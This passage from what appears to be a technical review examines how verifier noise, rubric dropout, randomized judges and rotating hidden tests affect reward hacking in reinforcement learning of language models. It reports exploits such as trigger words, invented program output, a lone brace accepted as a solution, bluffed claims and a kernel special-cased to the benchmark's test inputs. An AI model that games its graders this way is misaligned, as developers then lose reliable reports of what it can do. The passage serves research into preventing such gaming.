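Random pass/fail mistakes, as noted earlier, shrink the expected reward gap between correct and wrong responses. With $r^*$ equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and with false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the expected score is

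$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $\rho^+$, so the fraction of the learning signal that remains is $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. Flipping 10% of all verdicts gives $J = 0.8$, and flipping 30% gives $J = 0.4$. At 50%, $J$ is zero and no signal remains. Above 50%, $J$ is negative and training favors wrong responses.

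A weaker signal takes more samples to detect. The random error in an average of $N$ scores shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the number of samples has to grow roughly as $1/J^2$. Flipping 10% of scores requires 1.6 times as many samples, flipping 30% requires 6.3 times as many, and flipping 40% requires 25 times as many. These figures apply to prompts on which about half the responses pass. If only one in ten passes, the flips also make the scores much more variable, and the figures for 10% and 30% flips rise to about 2.6 and 16.

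A developer who adds the flips knows their rates and can undo their average effect. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that subtracting $\rho^+$ from each score and dividing by $J$ exactly restores the average update in Dr. GRPO. Deliberate flips in Dr. GRPO therefore amount to a smaller learning rate plus extra variance. If the errors are accidental, the developer must first estimate their rates. By El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, estimating $J$ to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence takes about 1,400 correct and 1,400 wrong responses at a 10% flip rate, and about 5,500 of each at 30%.

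Randomly flipping a verifier's verdicts affects an exploit that the verifier accepts in the same way as a correct response. Suppose the exploit always passes and honest attempts pass 60% of the time. Flipping 10% of verdicts lowers the exploit's pass rate to 90% and that of honest attempts to 58%. The exploit's lead shrinks from 40 percentage points to 32, but it stays ahead at any flip rate below 50%.

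### Training on flipped verdicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how flips affect a long GRPO run. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong response, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the noisy scores, then in their simplified model

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Whether training makes wrong responses rarer or more common depends only on the sign of $J$. As long as $J$ is positive, wrong responses eventually disappear, and noise affects only how long this takes. Rad and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with about 10,000 Python problems and 1,410 training steps, averaging five runs per setting. The model initially solved 12.8% of the validation problems. Training raised this share to 20.8% with accurate verdicts and to 13.4% at $J = 0$, but lowered it to 0.16% at $J = -0.1$.

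Three other experiments differ in how they apply the flips. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used Python problems. In some runs they flipped the test results for all the responses to a prompt together, and in others they flipped the results for individual responses. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped rewards question by question. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each response's verdict independently. All these researchers evaluated the trained models with accurate verifiers.

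| Experiment | Model and task | Flips | $J$ | Score without flips | Score with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 0.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| | | 70% false negatives only | 0.3 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| | | 70% false positives only | 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of groups | 0.8 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
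| | | 10% of responses | 0.8 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, math | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, math | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| | Qwen3-4B, math | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 |

Some models tolerate a lot of noise. Plesner and colleagues found average losses of less than 1 point with up to 20% of groups flipped and about 2 points at 30%, though the uncertainty is large. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, the Qwen model learned nothing at 50% flips, as expected, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4.

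### Why the losses differ so much

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and traced much of the disagreement among the studies to differences in the noise and the training setup.

One difference is whether responses in the same group share a flip. If the verifier reverses every verdict in a group, each advantage changes sign but keeps its size. As Plesner and colleagues show, the average advantage is then exactly $1 - 2f$ times the original, where $f$ is the share of groups flipped. A group in which every response is wrong still produces no update, because all its scores remain equal. (Noise shared within a group also matters when developers grade on a random part of a rubric.)

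Independent flips do more damage. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong and each verdict has a 10% chance of being flipped, the chance of at least one false pass is 57%. A single false pass among eight gets an advantage of about +2.6, more than the +1.7 that each passing response gets when two of eight correctly pass. On hard prompts, independent flips therefore produce large updates toward arbitrary wrong responses. These updates cancel only over many samples.

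The balance of false positives and false negatives also matters. At $J = 0.3$, Rad and colleagues' model did somewhat worse with false positives alone than with false negatives alone. Their equation for the whole run explains this better than their formula for the end of training, which they link to the result but which implies the opposite order. Early in training, when most responses are wrong, a 70% false-positive rate makes the scores far more variable than a 70% false-negative rate does, and learning is less than half as fast.

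Rad and colleagues ran their experiments without a KL penalty. With one, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal moves that point closer to the reference model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this lowers final accuracy, however long training lasts. Their experiments used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, but not GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. In a short test with noisy rewards, restoring this limit recovered about 6 points.

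Extra computation may not make up for the lost accuracy either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, in runs on school mathematics with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, noisy verdicts still lowered accuracy after a large increase in the number of responses per prompt.

The effect of random errors also depends on the model, which $J$ doesn't capture. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 under the same flip rates. Nobody has explained this difference well. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence is skewed toward that family.

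### Errors that the policy can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones on a task where every answer could be checked. The models learned to add and subtract long decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with a perfect verifier raised their accuracy from near 20% to about 90%. The researchers then built different flaws into the verifier and trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

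| Flaw in the verifier | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
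| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also did little harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. In an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo evaded the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

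Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every response passed by about step 50, so the advantages fell to almost zero and learning stalled. When it rewarded the word "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy again stalled. When it rewarded "python", they wrote something like a program, made up its output and gave that number as the answer. Because these responses earned the same reward as correct solutions, the models lost the arithmetic ability they had started with.

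To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier to compute the average advantage of responses containing a given trigger. They then tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. Rewarding a phrase usually led to collapse if the phrase was common at the start and the responses containing it were worse than average. Rewarding "Reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of the initial responses, led the model to repeat its instructions over and over, and accuracy ended at 2%. Responses containing "Let me verify" were equally poor, but the phrase appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy.

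The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results. Outcomes also depended on what the model tended to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it never encountered the verifier flaw involving that word.

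Verifiers with naturally occurring flaws show both patterns. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines unit tests that accept some wrong programs. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training in any of the three model families. In another case that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that began with a stock opening. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

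### When an unreliable exploit stops paying

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" flaw unreliable, which is the most direct test so far of whether randomness can discourage models from exploiting a flaw. The verifier still accepted every correct answer, but it accepted wrong answers containing "python" only some of the time. When it did so 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the flaw, and training was almost as fast as with a perfect verifier.

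Egashira and colleagues don't give a condition for when this works, but a simple one fits their results. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $h$ and a wrong answer with the trigger passes with probability $q$, the exploit earns more reward on average whenever $q > h$. Honest accuracy started near 0.2, so even a trigger that worked half the time earned more at first. Honest accuracy probably passed 0.5 before the exploit could take over, but it would have had to reach 0.8 to match a trigger that worked 80% of the time. On a task where honest accuracy stays at 0.3, an exploit that works half the time would keep its advantage, and training should eventually favor it.

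Flipping verdicts at random does not have this effect, because it makes correct answers fail as often as exploits. In the experiment, only the exploit became unreliable. To reproduce that result, a developer needs a check that catches the exploit at least some of the time and does not penalize honest work. The unpredictability is again unnecessary, because giving the exploit a fixed score of 0.5 would lower its average reward just as much.

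Egashira and colleagues tried such a check by using the perfect verifier on some training steps and the flawed one on the rest. For the flaws that had only stalled learning, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough that learning was delayed rather than stalled. With "python", infrequent checks slowed the collapse, but preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step. This matches the results with the unreliable flaw, since a wrong answer containing "python" earns 0.9 on average if one step in ten uses the perfect verifier, and 0.5 if every second step does.

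Even frequent checks usually did not remove the trigger. The models learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the steps that used the accurate one. The developer avoids a collapse but has to run a trusted verifier on half the steps and gets little from the other half.

### Equal average rewards with opposite outcomes

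The average reward for honest work can also change as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with a logic task. The model receives some facts and rules and must say whether a given conclusion follows from them. If it says yes, it earns a reward of $b$ even without a proof, so it can always bluff. (Bottman and Oblomkov chose this reward to imitate claims that tests cannot confirm, such as "this program is correct".) If it says no, it must list everything that does follow, and it earns $r$ if a checker finds the list valid. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the bluff earns $b$ and the honest answer earns $pr$ on average, where $p$ is the share of the model's lists that are valid.

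They compared the checker with a lottery. Whenever the model said no, the lottery paid $r$ with a fixed probability equal to the model's initial $p$, whether or not the list was valid. Both rewards therefore had the same expected payoff at the start. In one comparison, they set $pr/b$ to 0.95, which slightly favored bluffing, and ran each version four times. Honesty fell at first with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%, but it collapsed in all four runs with the lottery.

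The checker did better than the lottery because it rewarded improvement, while the lottery gave the same reward for a bad list as for a good one. As the model's lists got better under the checker, $p$ rose, and honest answers began to earn more reward than bluffs before the model had stopped giving them. This is possible only near the break-even point. On a harder version with $pr/b = 0.92$, honesty ended between 20% and 47% with the checker and at almost zero with the lottery.

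Randomly reversing 10% of a checker's verdicts is equivalent to replacing 20% of them with coin tosses. On average, it reduces the reward for turning an invalid list into a valid one by a fifth. If a model is learning the honest skill and the exploit at similar rates, this noise could therefore favor the exploit by slowing progress on the honest skill.

Raising the payoff for honest answers helps up to a point. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, though some bluffed more at first, because "yes" is the right answer on other problems and training on those makes the model say it more often on all problems. Bottman and Oblomkov also tested a programming version, in which the model earns $r$ for showing that a program has a bug. When they raised $pr/b$ to 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. On the harder logic task, it worked better to start with a high payoff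 for honesty and cut it once the model had improved. Three runs trained this way stayed at least 67% honest after the cut, while runs of the same model trained at the lower ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

### Noise that speeds up training

Random noise can also help training in ways unrelated to exploits. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reward dithering", adds small random amounts to discrete scores, such as pass or fail. GRPO normally learns nothing from a group of responses with identical scores. Dithering makes the scores slightly different, so the model keeps changing and may find better responses. Wei and colleagues report that ReDit matched ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps.

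Dithering doesn't make exploits less rewarding, because its noise averages zero and leaves every response's expected reward unchanged. When all responses in a group have the same score, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies tiny noise into full-sized advantages. These push the model in random directions, which may help it explore but provides no information about response quality.

### Why purely random rewards sometimes raise scores

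Some models improve even when the rewards are entirely random. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on newer problems.

One explanation is that GRPO's limit on update size keeps random pushes from fully canceling out, so training strengthens habits the model already has, such as Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in a code-like style. Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math saw the test problems during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another proposed explanation is that random rewards harm stronger models less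 because these models produce fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found evidence that none of these is the whole explanation. They saw gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models could not have memorized. They also trained two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points in its original training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Both had learned from the same number of wrongly rewarded responses, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

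In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. They conclude that some models have abilities they don't yet use reliably, and that training on prompts resembling the task can make them use these abilities more reliably even when the rewards don't depend on correctness. But the results varied greatly between runs, so this is not a dependable way to train a model.

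These findings make it harder to test noisy feedback as a defense against reward hacking. If a model scores higher after a developer adds noise, the noise may have brought out an existing ability without deterring any exploit. To check, the developer can also train the same model on purely random rewards and measure how often each version uses known exploits.

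## Grading on a random part of the rubric

Flipping a verifier's verdicts at random weakens the reward for honest work as much as the reward for exploits. Leaving out a random part of the grading criteria could weaken the reward for exploits more, because an exploit that relies on a few criteria gains nothing from them when they are missing. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical and science questions, for which developers often use rubrics because no verifier can check the answers.

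One of their rubrics is for a question about nursemaid's elbow, an injury common in small children. Its 16 criteria include giving the age range in which the injury is most common and keeping the answer brief. Many rubrics also contain generic criteria, such as being well organized. A policy can satisfy that criterion on every prompt by opening with a bulleted summary, whatever else the answer contains.

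### One random mask for each prompt

A judge marks each criterion $k$ as met ($s_k = 1$) or not met ($s_k = 0$), and the usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response $y$ meets. Rubric Dropout computes this share on a random subset:

$$\tilde R(y; m) = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts and 0 if it doesn't. At every training step, the training code draws a new *mask* $m$ for each prompt. The mask drops about a fraction $f$ of the criteria but always keeps at least three. The judge still marks the whole rubric in a single call, so judging takes the same amount of compute as it would without the mask.

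All the responses to a prompt must share one mask. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a response meets six of them. If the mask keeps five criteria, the response can score anywhere from 0.2 to 1. With separate masks, two identical responses could receive those two scores, and GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other. A shared mask gives them the same score. It also gives the whole group the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

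### What dropout does to the advantage

Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be response $i$'s mark on criterion $k$ minus the group's average mark on it. Leaving out the denominator, the advantage before GRPO's division is

$$u_i(m) = \sum_k m_k\, w_k\, \delta_{k,i}$$

If the mask keeps each criterion independently with probability $1-f$, then $m_k$ has mean $1-f$ and variance $f(1-f)$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,i}, \qquad \text{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

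The average advantage is the full-rubric advantage multiplied by $1-f$. This factor is the same for every response, so before the division, dropout changes only the overall scale and the noise. Because the variance adds up squares, the noise is largest for a response whose advantage comes from one criterion. Suppose one response leads its group by 0.8 on a single criterion of weight 1, and another leads its own group by 0.1 on each of eight such criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both have an average advantage of 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the first response and 0.14 for the second.

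Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of exploits that depend on one criterion, but they offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism. Noise alone would not change which responses training favors in the end, by the averaging argument discussed earlier.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which their result leaves out, may matter more. Suppose half the responses in a group use an exploit that meets one criterion of weight 3, and the other half are honest and meet two criteria of weight 1 that the exploiting responses miss. On the full rubric, the exploiting responses score 3 and the honest ones score 2, which the division turns into an advantage of +1 for the exploiting responses. If each criterion is dropped half the time, the exploiting responses score higher whenever their criterion counts, which is 50% of the time. The honest responses score higher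 when that criterion is dropped and at least one of theirs counts, which is 37.5% of the time. Because the division makes every lead the same size, the exploiting responses' average advantage falls from 1 to 0.125.

Dropout can also work against honest responses. If honest responses meet the weight-3 criterion, for instance by telling the user to call an ambulance, and exploits meet two minor criteria, dropout cuts the honest responses' advantage from 1 to 0.125. Dropout favors responses that are a little better on many criteria, and whether those are the honest ones depends on the rubric.

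### Gold scores with and without dropout

Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, sampling 16 responses per prompt. The rubrics averaged about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions with their own rubrics. The medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with criteria written by physicians, and the 368 science questions came from the ResearchQA benchmark.

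Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Each cell in the table shows the highest gold score in the first 600 steps, followed by the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and domain | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 → 28.2 | 30.9 → 29.2 | 31.5 → 30.1 |
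| 8B, science | 67.5 → 50.4 | 69.4 → 56.8 | 69.8 → 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 → 23.2 | 28.0 → 23.9 | 28.8 → 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 → 41.6 | 62.6 → 47.0 | 63.4 → 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 → 16.3 | 20.1 → 18.0 | 19.8 → 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 → 34.4 | 53.6 → 36.8 | 52.3 → 37.8 |

Gold scores fell after their peak in every run, but they usually fell less with dropout. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points when the mask dropped half the criteria.

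Dropout did little to raise the peaks. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, above the 57.4 that the best dropout run averaged later on. Dropout is therefore mainly useful to developers who cannot tell when quality has peaked. The gold judge can be used to find the peak, but it costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a signal that takes fewer resources to compute. The researchers generate responses with the rubric included in the policy's prompt, then compare how likely the policy is to produce those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of when scores from a panel of stronger judges peaked.

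The training judge's scores on the full training rubrics stayed within 1.5 points of those in the runs without dropout, so dropout did not simply slow training down. With dropout, the responses actually met more of the criteria that the training judge accepted. At step 600, the training judge accepted 88% to 90% of the science criteria in each of the largest model's runs, while the gold judge accepted 46% without dropout and 53% with half the criteria dropped. The gains were greatest on criteria that required comparisons, limitations or impact. Late in training without dropout, the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all the science responses reached the length limit.

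By step 600, training had gone through the prompts only about 1.3 times, so the policy had trained on most of them under a single mask. Any benefit up to then came mostly from varying the criteria across prompts. Yang and colleagues extended the largest model's runs, both those without dropout and those with half the criteria dropped, to two full passes through the data. The dropout runs stayed ahead in both domains.

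### How much the single runs can show

Chance could explain some of the differences, because Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, except for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria dropped. Its two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 over the late window, compared with 23.2 for the run without dropout, so the 3-point gain in the table disappeared in the repeat run. No other medical gain is larger than that. In science, the largest model gained 6.4 and 7 points, about twice the difference between the repeated runs. Of the 12 dropout results in the table, 11 are above their baselines and one ties. A real effect in science is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

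The same caution applies to the choice of dropout rate, which Yang and colleagues varied for the largest model in medicine:

| Criteria dropped | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.2 |
| 20% | 28.7 |
| 30% | 29.2 |
| 40% | 28.5 |
| 50% | 30.1 |
| 60% | 27.7 |

(The 60% run ended early, so its average covers steps 400 to 540.)

A 60% dropout rate did slightly worse than no dropout. Yang and colleagues think this is because the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that makes an answer good. The noise from dropout alone would not explain the reversal, since $f(1-f)$ is 0.24 at both 40% and 60%. But the scores at those two rates differ by less than a point, which could easily be chance.

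They also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which the responses in a group differ. It scored 27.0, below the run without dropout, and the gold judge rejected more of the criteria that the training judge had accepted. They suspect that reweighting focuses training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game, but they ran only a simplified version of POW3R, and only once. Emphasizing informative criteria is not always harmful. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) also takes account of how well each criterion separates good responses from bad ones. Its method estimates overall quality from the whole pattern of marks, and it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO on hard medical and science criteria.

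### Dropping related criteria together

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria. In the one for nursemaid's elbow, three criteria reward saying that the injury becomes much less common after about age 5. If the mask drops each criterion independently half the time, all three are missing in $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of steps, and saying this still earns some reward in the other 87.5%.

*Block Dropout* keeps or drops such criteria together. If all three are in one block, the requirement disappears in 50% of steps. Each criterion still counts half the time, so the average reward is the same as with independent dropout before GRPO's division, but the results differ after it. Suppose the exploit in the earlier example meets three copies of a requirement, each with a weight of 1, instead of one criterion with a weight of 3. Independent dropout then reduces its average advantage from 1 only to about 0.31,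 while dropping the copies together brings it back down to 0.125.

Before training, Yang and colleagues use a language model to measure how similar the criteria are in meaning, and they group similar criteria into blocks. This misses some repetition. In the same medical rubric, two criteria that both ask for a peak age of 2 to 3 years end up in different blocks. Repetition also makes ordinary dropout weaker than its nominal rate suggests. In a check on eight science prompts, dropping half the criteria independently removed only about 20% of the variation in reward between responses. Yang and colleagues estimate that dropping whole blocks would remove about 30%.

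At a dropout rate of 50%, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 gold points higher than independent dropout for all three model sizes in both domains. The 2.8-point difference comes from the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, where each method had two runs. Yang and colleagues compare the later run of each, which scored 25.9 with Block Dropout and 23.1 with independent dropout. In the earlier runs, independent dropout scored higher, with 26.2 against 25.1.

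### Flaws that dropping criteria leaves in place

With dropout, the grade is still a sum of points, so a response can make up for a serious omission with minor extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much harm this can do in medicine. Ordinary rubric training raised a Qwen3-4B model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of detailed criteria used in training. But its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the response makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

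The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what the reward encouraged. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Grading on a random subset of equally weighted criteria gives the same score on average as using the full rubric, so it would leave these incentives largely unchanged.

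Combining the same criteria differently did help. The researchers sorted them into groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the lost points on the physicians' criteria. Changing the weights did not help. They did not test dropout, so its effect on this measure is unknown.

Dropout also cannot penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, even training with a strong judge produced a policy that only judges using the rubrics preferred to the untrained model. Judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model and found the trained one less accurate and less concise. The gold judge in the dropout experiments also used rubrics, so it could have missed this kind of damage. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training, as a complement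 to dropout.

### Drawing the grader at random

A developer could also randomize the graders, by keeping a large pool of verifiers or judges with different training histories and having a random few grade each response. An exploit would then have to work on most of the pool to earn a high reward reliably.

The acceptance rates of real judges give some idea of what this would achieve. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) studied worthless answers that some judges accept as correct solutions to math problems, such as a single opening brace. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to occasionally produce several kinds of these answers, then trained it with GRPO against one judge at a time. For each kind, they computed its *exposure*, the number of times per training step that the policy would produce it and the judge would accept it. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy came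 to exploit one of these kinds of answer, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before this happened.

One of their judges accepted the brace on 63% of problems, while another, xVerify, accepted it on at most 0.4%. Suppose the policy writes a brace in 2% of its responses, with 256 responses per step. Under the first judge alone, the brace receives about 3.2 rewards per step. If a coin toss picks the judge for each response, it receives about 1.6. In the main runs, no policy exploited a flaw with an exposure below 1.9 within 300 steps, so the coin toss might prevent the exploit from spreading in a run of that length. But the brace would still pass about 32% of the time, and the original model solved only about 17% of the hard problems, so the exploit would probably spread in a longer run. Using xVerify alone would be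 safer than either option, so mixing in a worse judge makes sense only if it catches something that the better one misses.

A random draw may also steer the policy toward flaws that the judges share. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy replaced its first exploit with another that the judge accepted more often. With a pool of judges, the exploits accepted most often on average are those that fool most of the pool. Shared flaws are common. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as a stronger judge, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

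*CyclicJudge* (2026) finds that consistent differences in strictness between judges account for more of the variation in benchmark scores than random noise does. It cancels these differences by rotating through the judges in a fixed order, which takes only one judge call per response. In GRPO, if judges of different strictness graded the same group, some responses would score higher only because a lenient judge graded them. Using one judge for the whole group avoids this, though the developer should then skip dividing by the standard deviation, for the reason given earlier.

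Experiments that draw judges or their prompts at random during training are hard to find. Liu and colleagues leave updating the judge's prompt or rubric, and using several judges, to future work.

Some researchers change the grading during training, but not at random. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the policy starts with one criterion and gets a new one every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. The interval is meant to give the policy enough time to learn a criterion but not enough to over-optimize it.

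*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the grading in response to what the policy does. A language model periodically reads the policy's responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor, and writes penalties for them. A judge then applies the penalties to every response, which directly lowers an exploit's average reward. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results.

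### Changing the hidden tests

Varying the tests is better justified when a policy writes programs, because a fixed set of tests covers only a few of the possible inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a program that GPT-5.5 wrote to replace negative numbers with zero. If the input had the exact dimensions used in the benchmark's test, the program returned it unchanged. All the numbers in the test were positive, so the answer was correct, and the program ran 374 times faster than the standard version. It contained a genuine implementation for inputs with other dimensions.

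Varying only the dimensions would not have revealed an error, because the program would have run its genuine code on the new sizes. The shortcut would have kept earning reward whenever the original size came up. Even a single fixed test with negative numbers would have exposed the shortcut.

Random tests are more useful when nobody knows in advance which inputs will reveal a flaw. Suppose a program is wrong on 10% of inputs but passes a fixed set of 20 tests, so it earns full reward every time. If the developer instead draws 20 new inputs at each step, the program passes all of them with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Unlike random flips, this lowers the reward only for programs that contain errors. It also lets the developer train against the average over millions of possible tests while running only 20 at a time. New inputs also prevent a program from reusing stored answers, which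 is why *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for fast graphics-chip code, runs several correctness checks on random inputs.

The closest experiment on changing tests during training is *Code-A1* (2026), though its tests are targeted rather than random. It trains two models together, one that writes programs and one that reads each program and writes tests to break it. A reference solution supplies the correct result for each test. The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks for a program writer with 1.5 billion parameters.

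| Tests used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| New tests at each step, plus an archive of tests that earlier programs failed | 56.95 |
| Fixed tests written by the trained test model | 56.75 |
| Fixed tests written by people | 56.23 |
| New tests at each step, without the archive | 55.78 |
| New tests written without seeing the program, plus the archive | 55.00 |

Renewing the tests gained only 0.2 points over a fixed set from the same test model. Without the archive, renewing them did worse than using either fixed set, because the program writer reintroduced bugs it had already fixed. Letting the test model see the program made a bigger difference, almost 2 points. These benchmarks measure coding ability, so they don't show whether changing the tests made exploits rarer. The results do suggest that a developer who rotates hidden tests should keep reusing the ones that caught earlier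 mistakes.

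## Combining several reward models or judges

A developer can run several graders on every response instead of drawing one at random. This takes more compute, but it shows where their scores differ. An exploit that depends on one grader's flaw gets a high score from that grader and lower scores from the others, so the developer can cut the reward wherever the scores diverge.

### Three ways to turn several scores into one

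Suppose $k$ graders give a response the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$. The developer can train on their mean, on their minimum, or on their mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of their variance:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_\lambda = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2$$

The variance penalty makes uneven scores worth less, much as a risk-averse worker values uncertain pay below its average.

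For example, suppose five graders score an honest response 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. An exploit gets 1 from each grader it fools and 0.2 from the others.

| | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − 2 × variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| Exploit, 2 graders fooled | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| Exploit, 3 graders fooled | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.2 |
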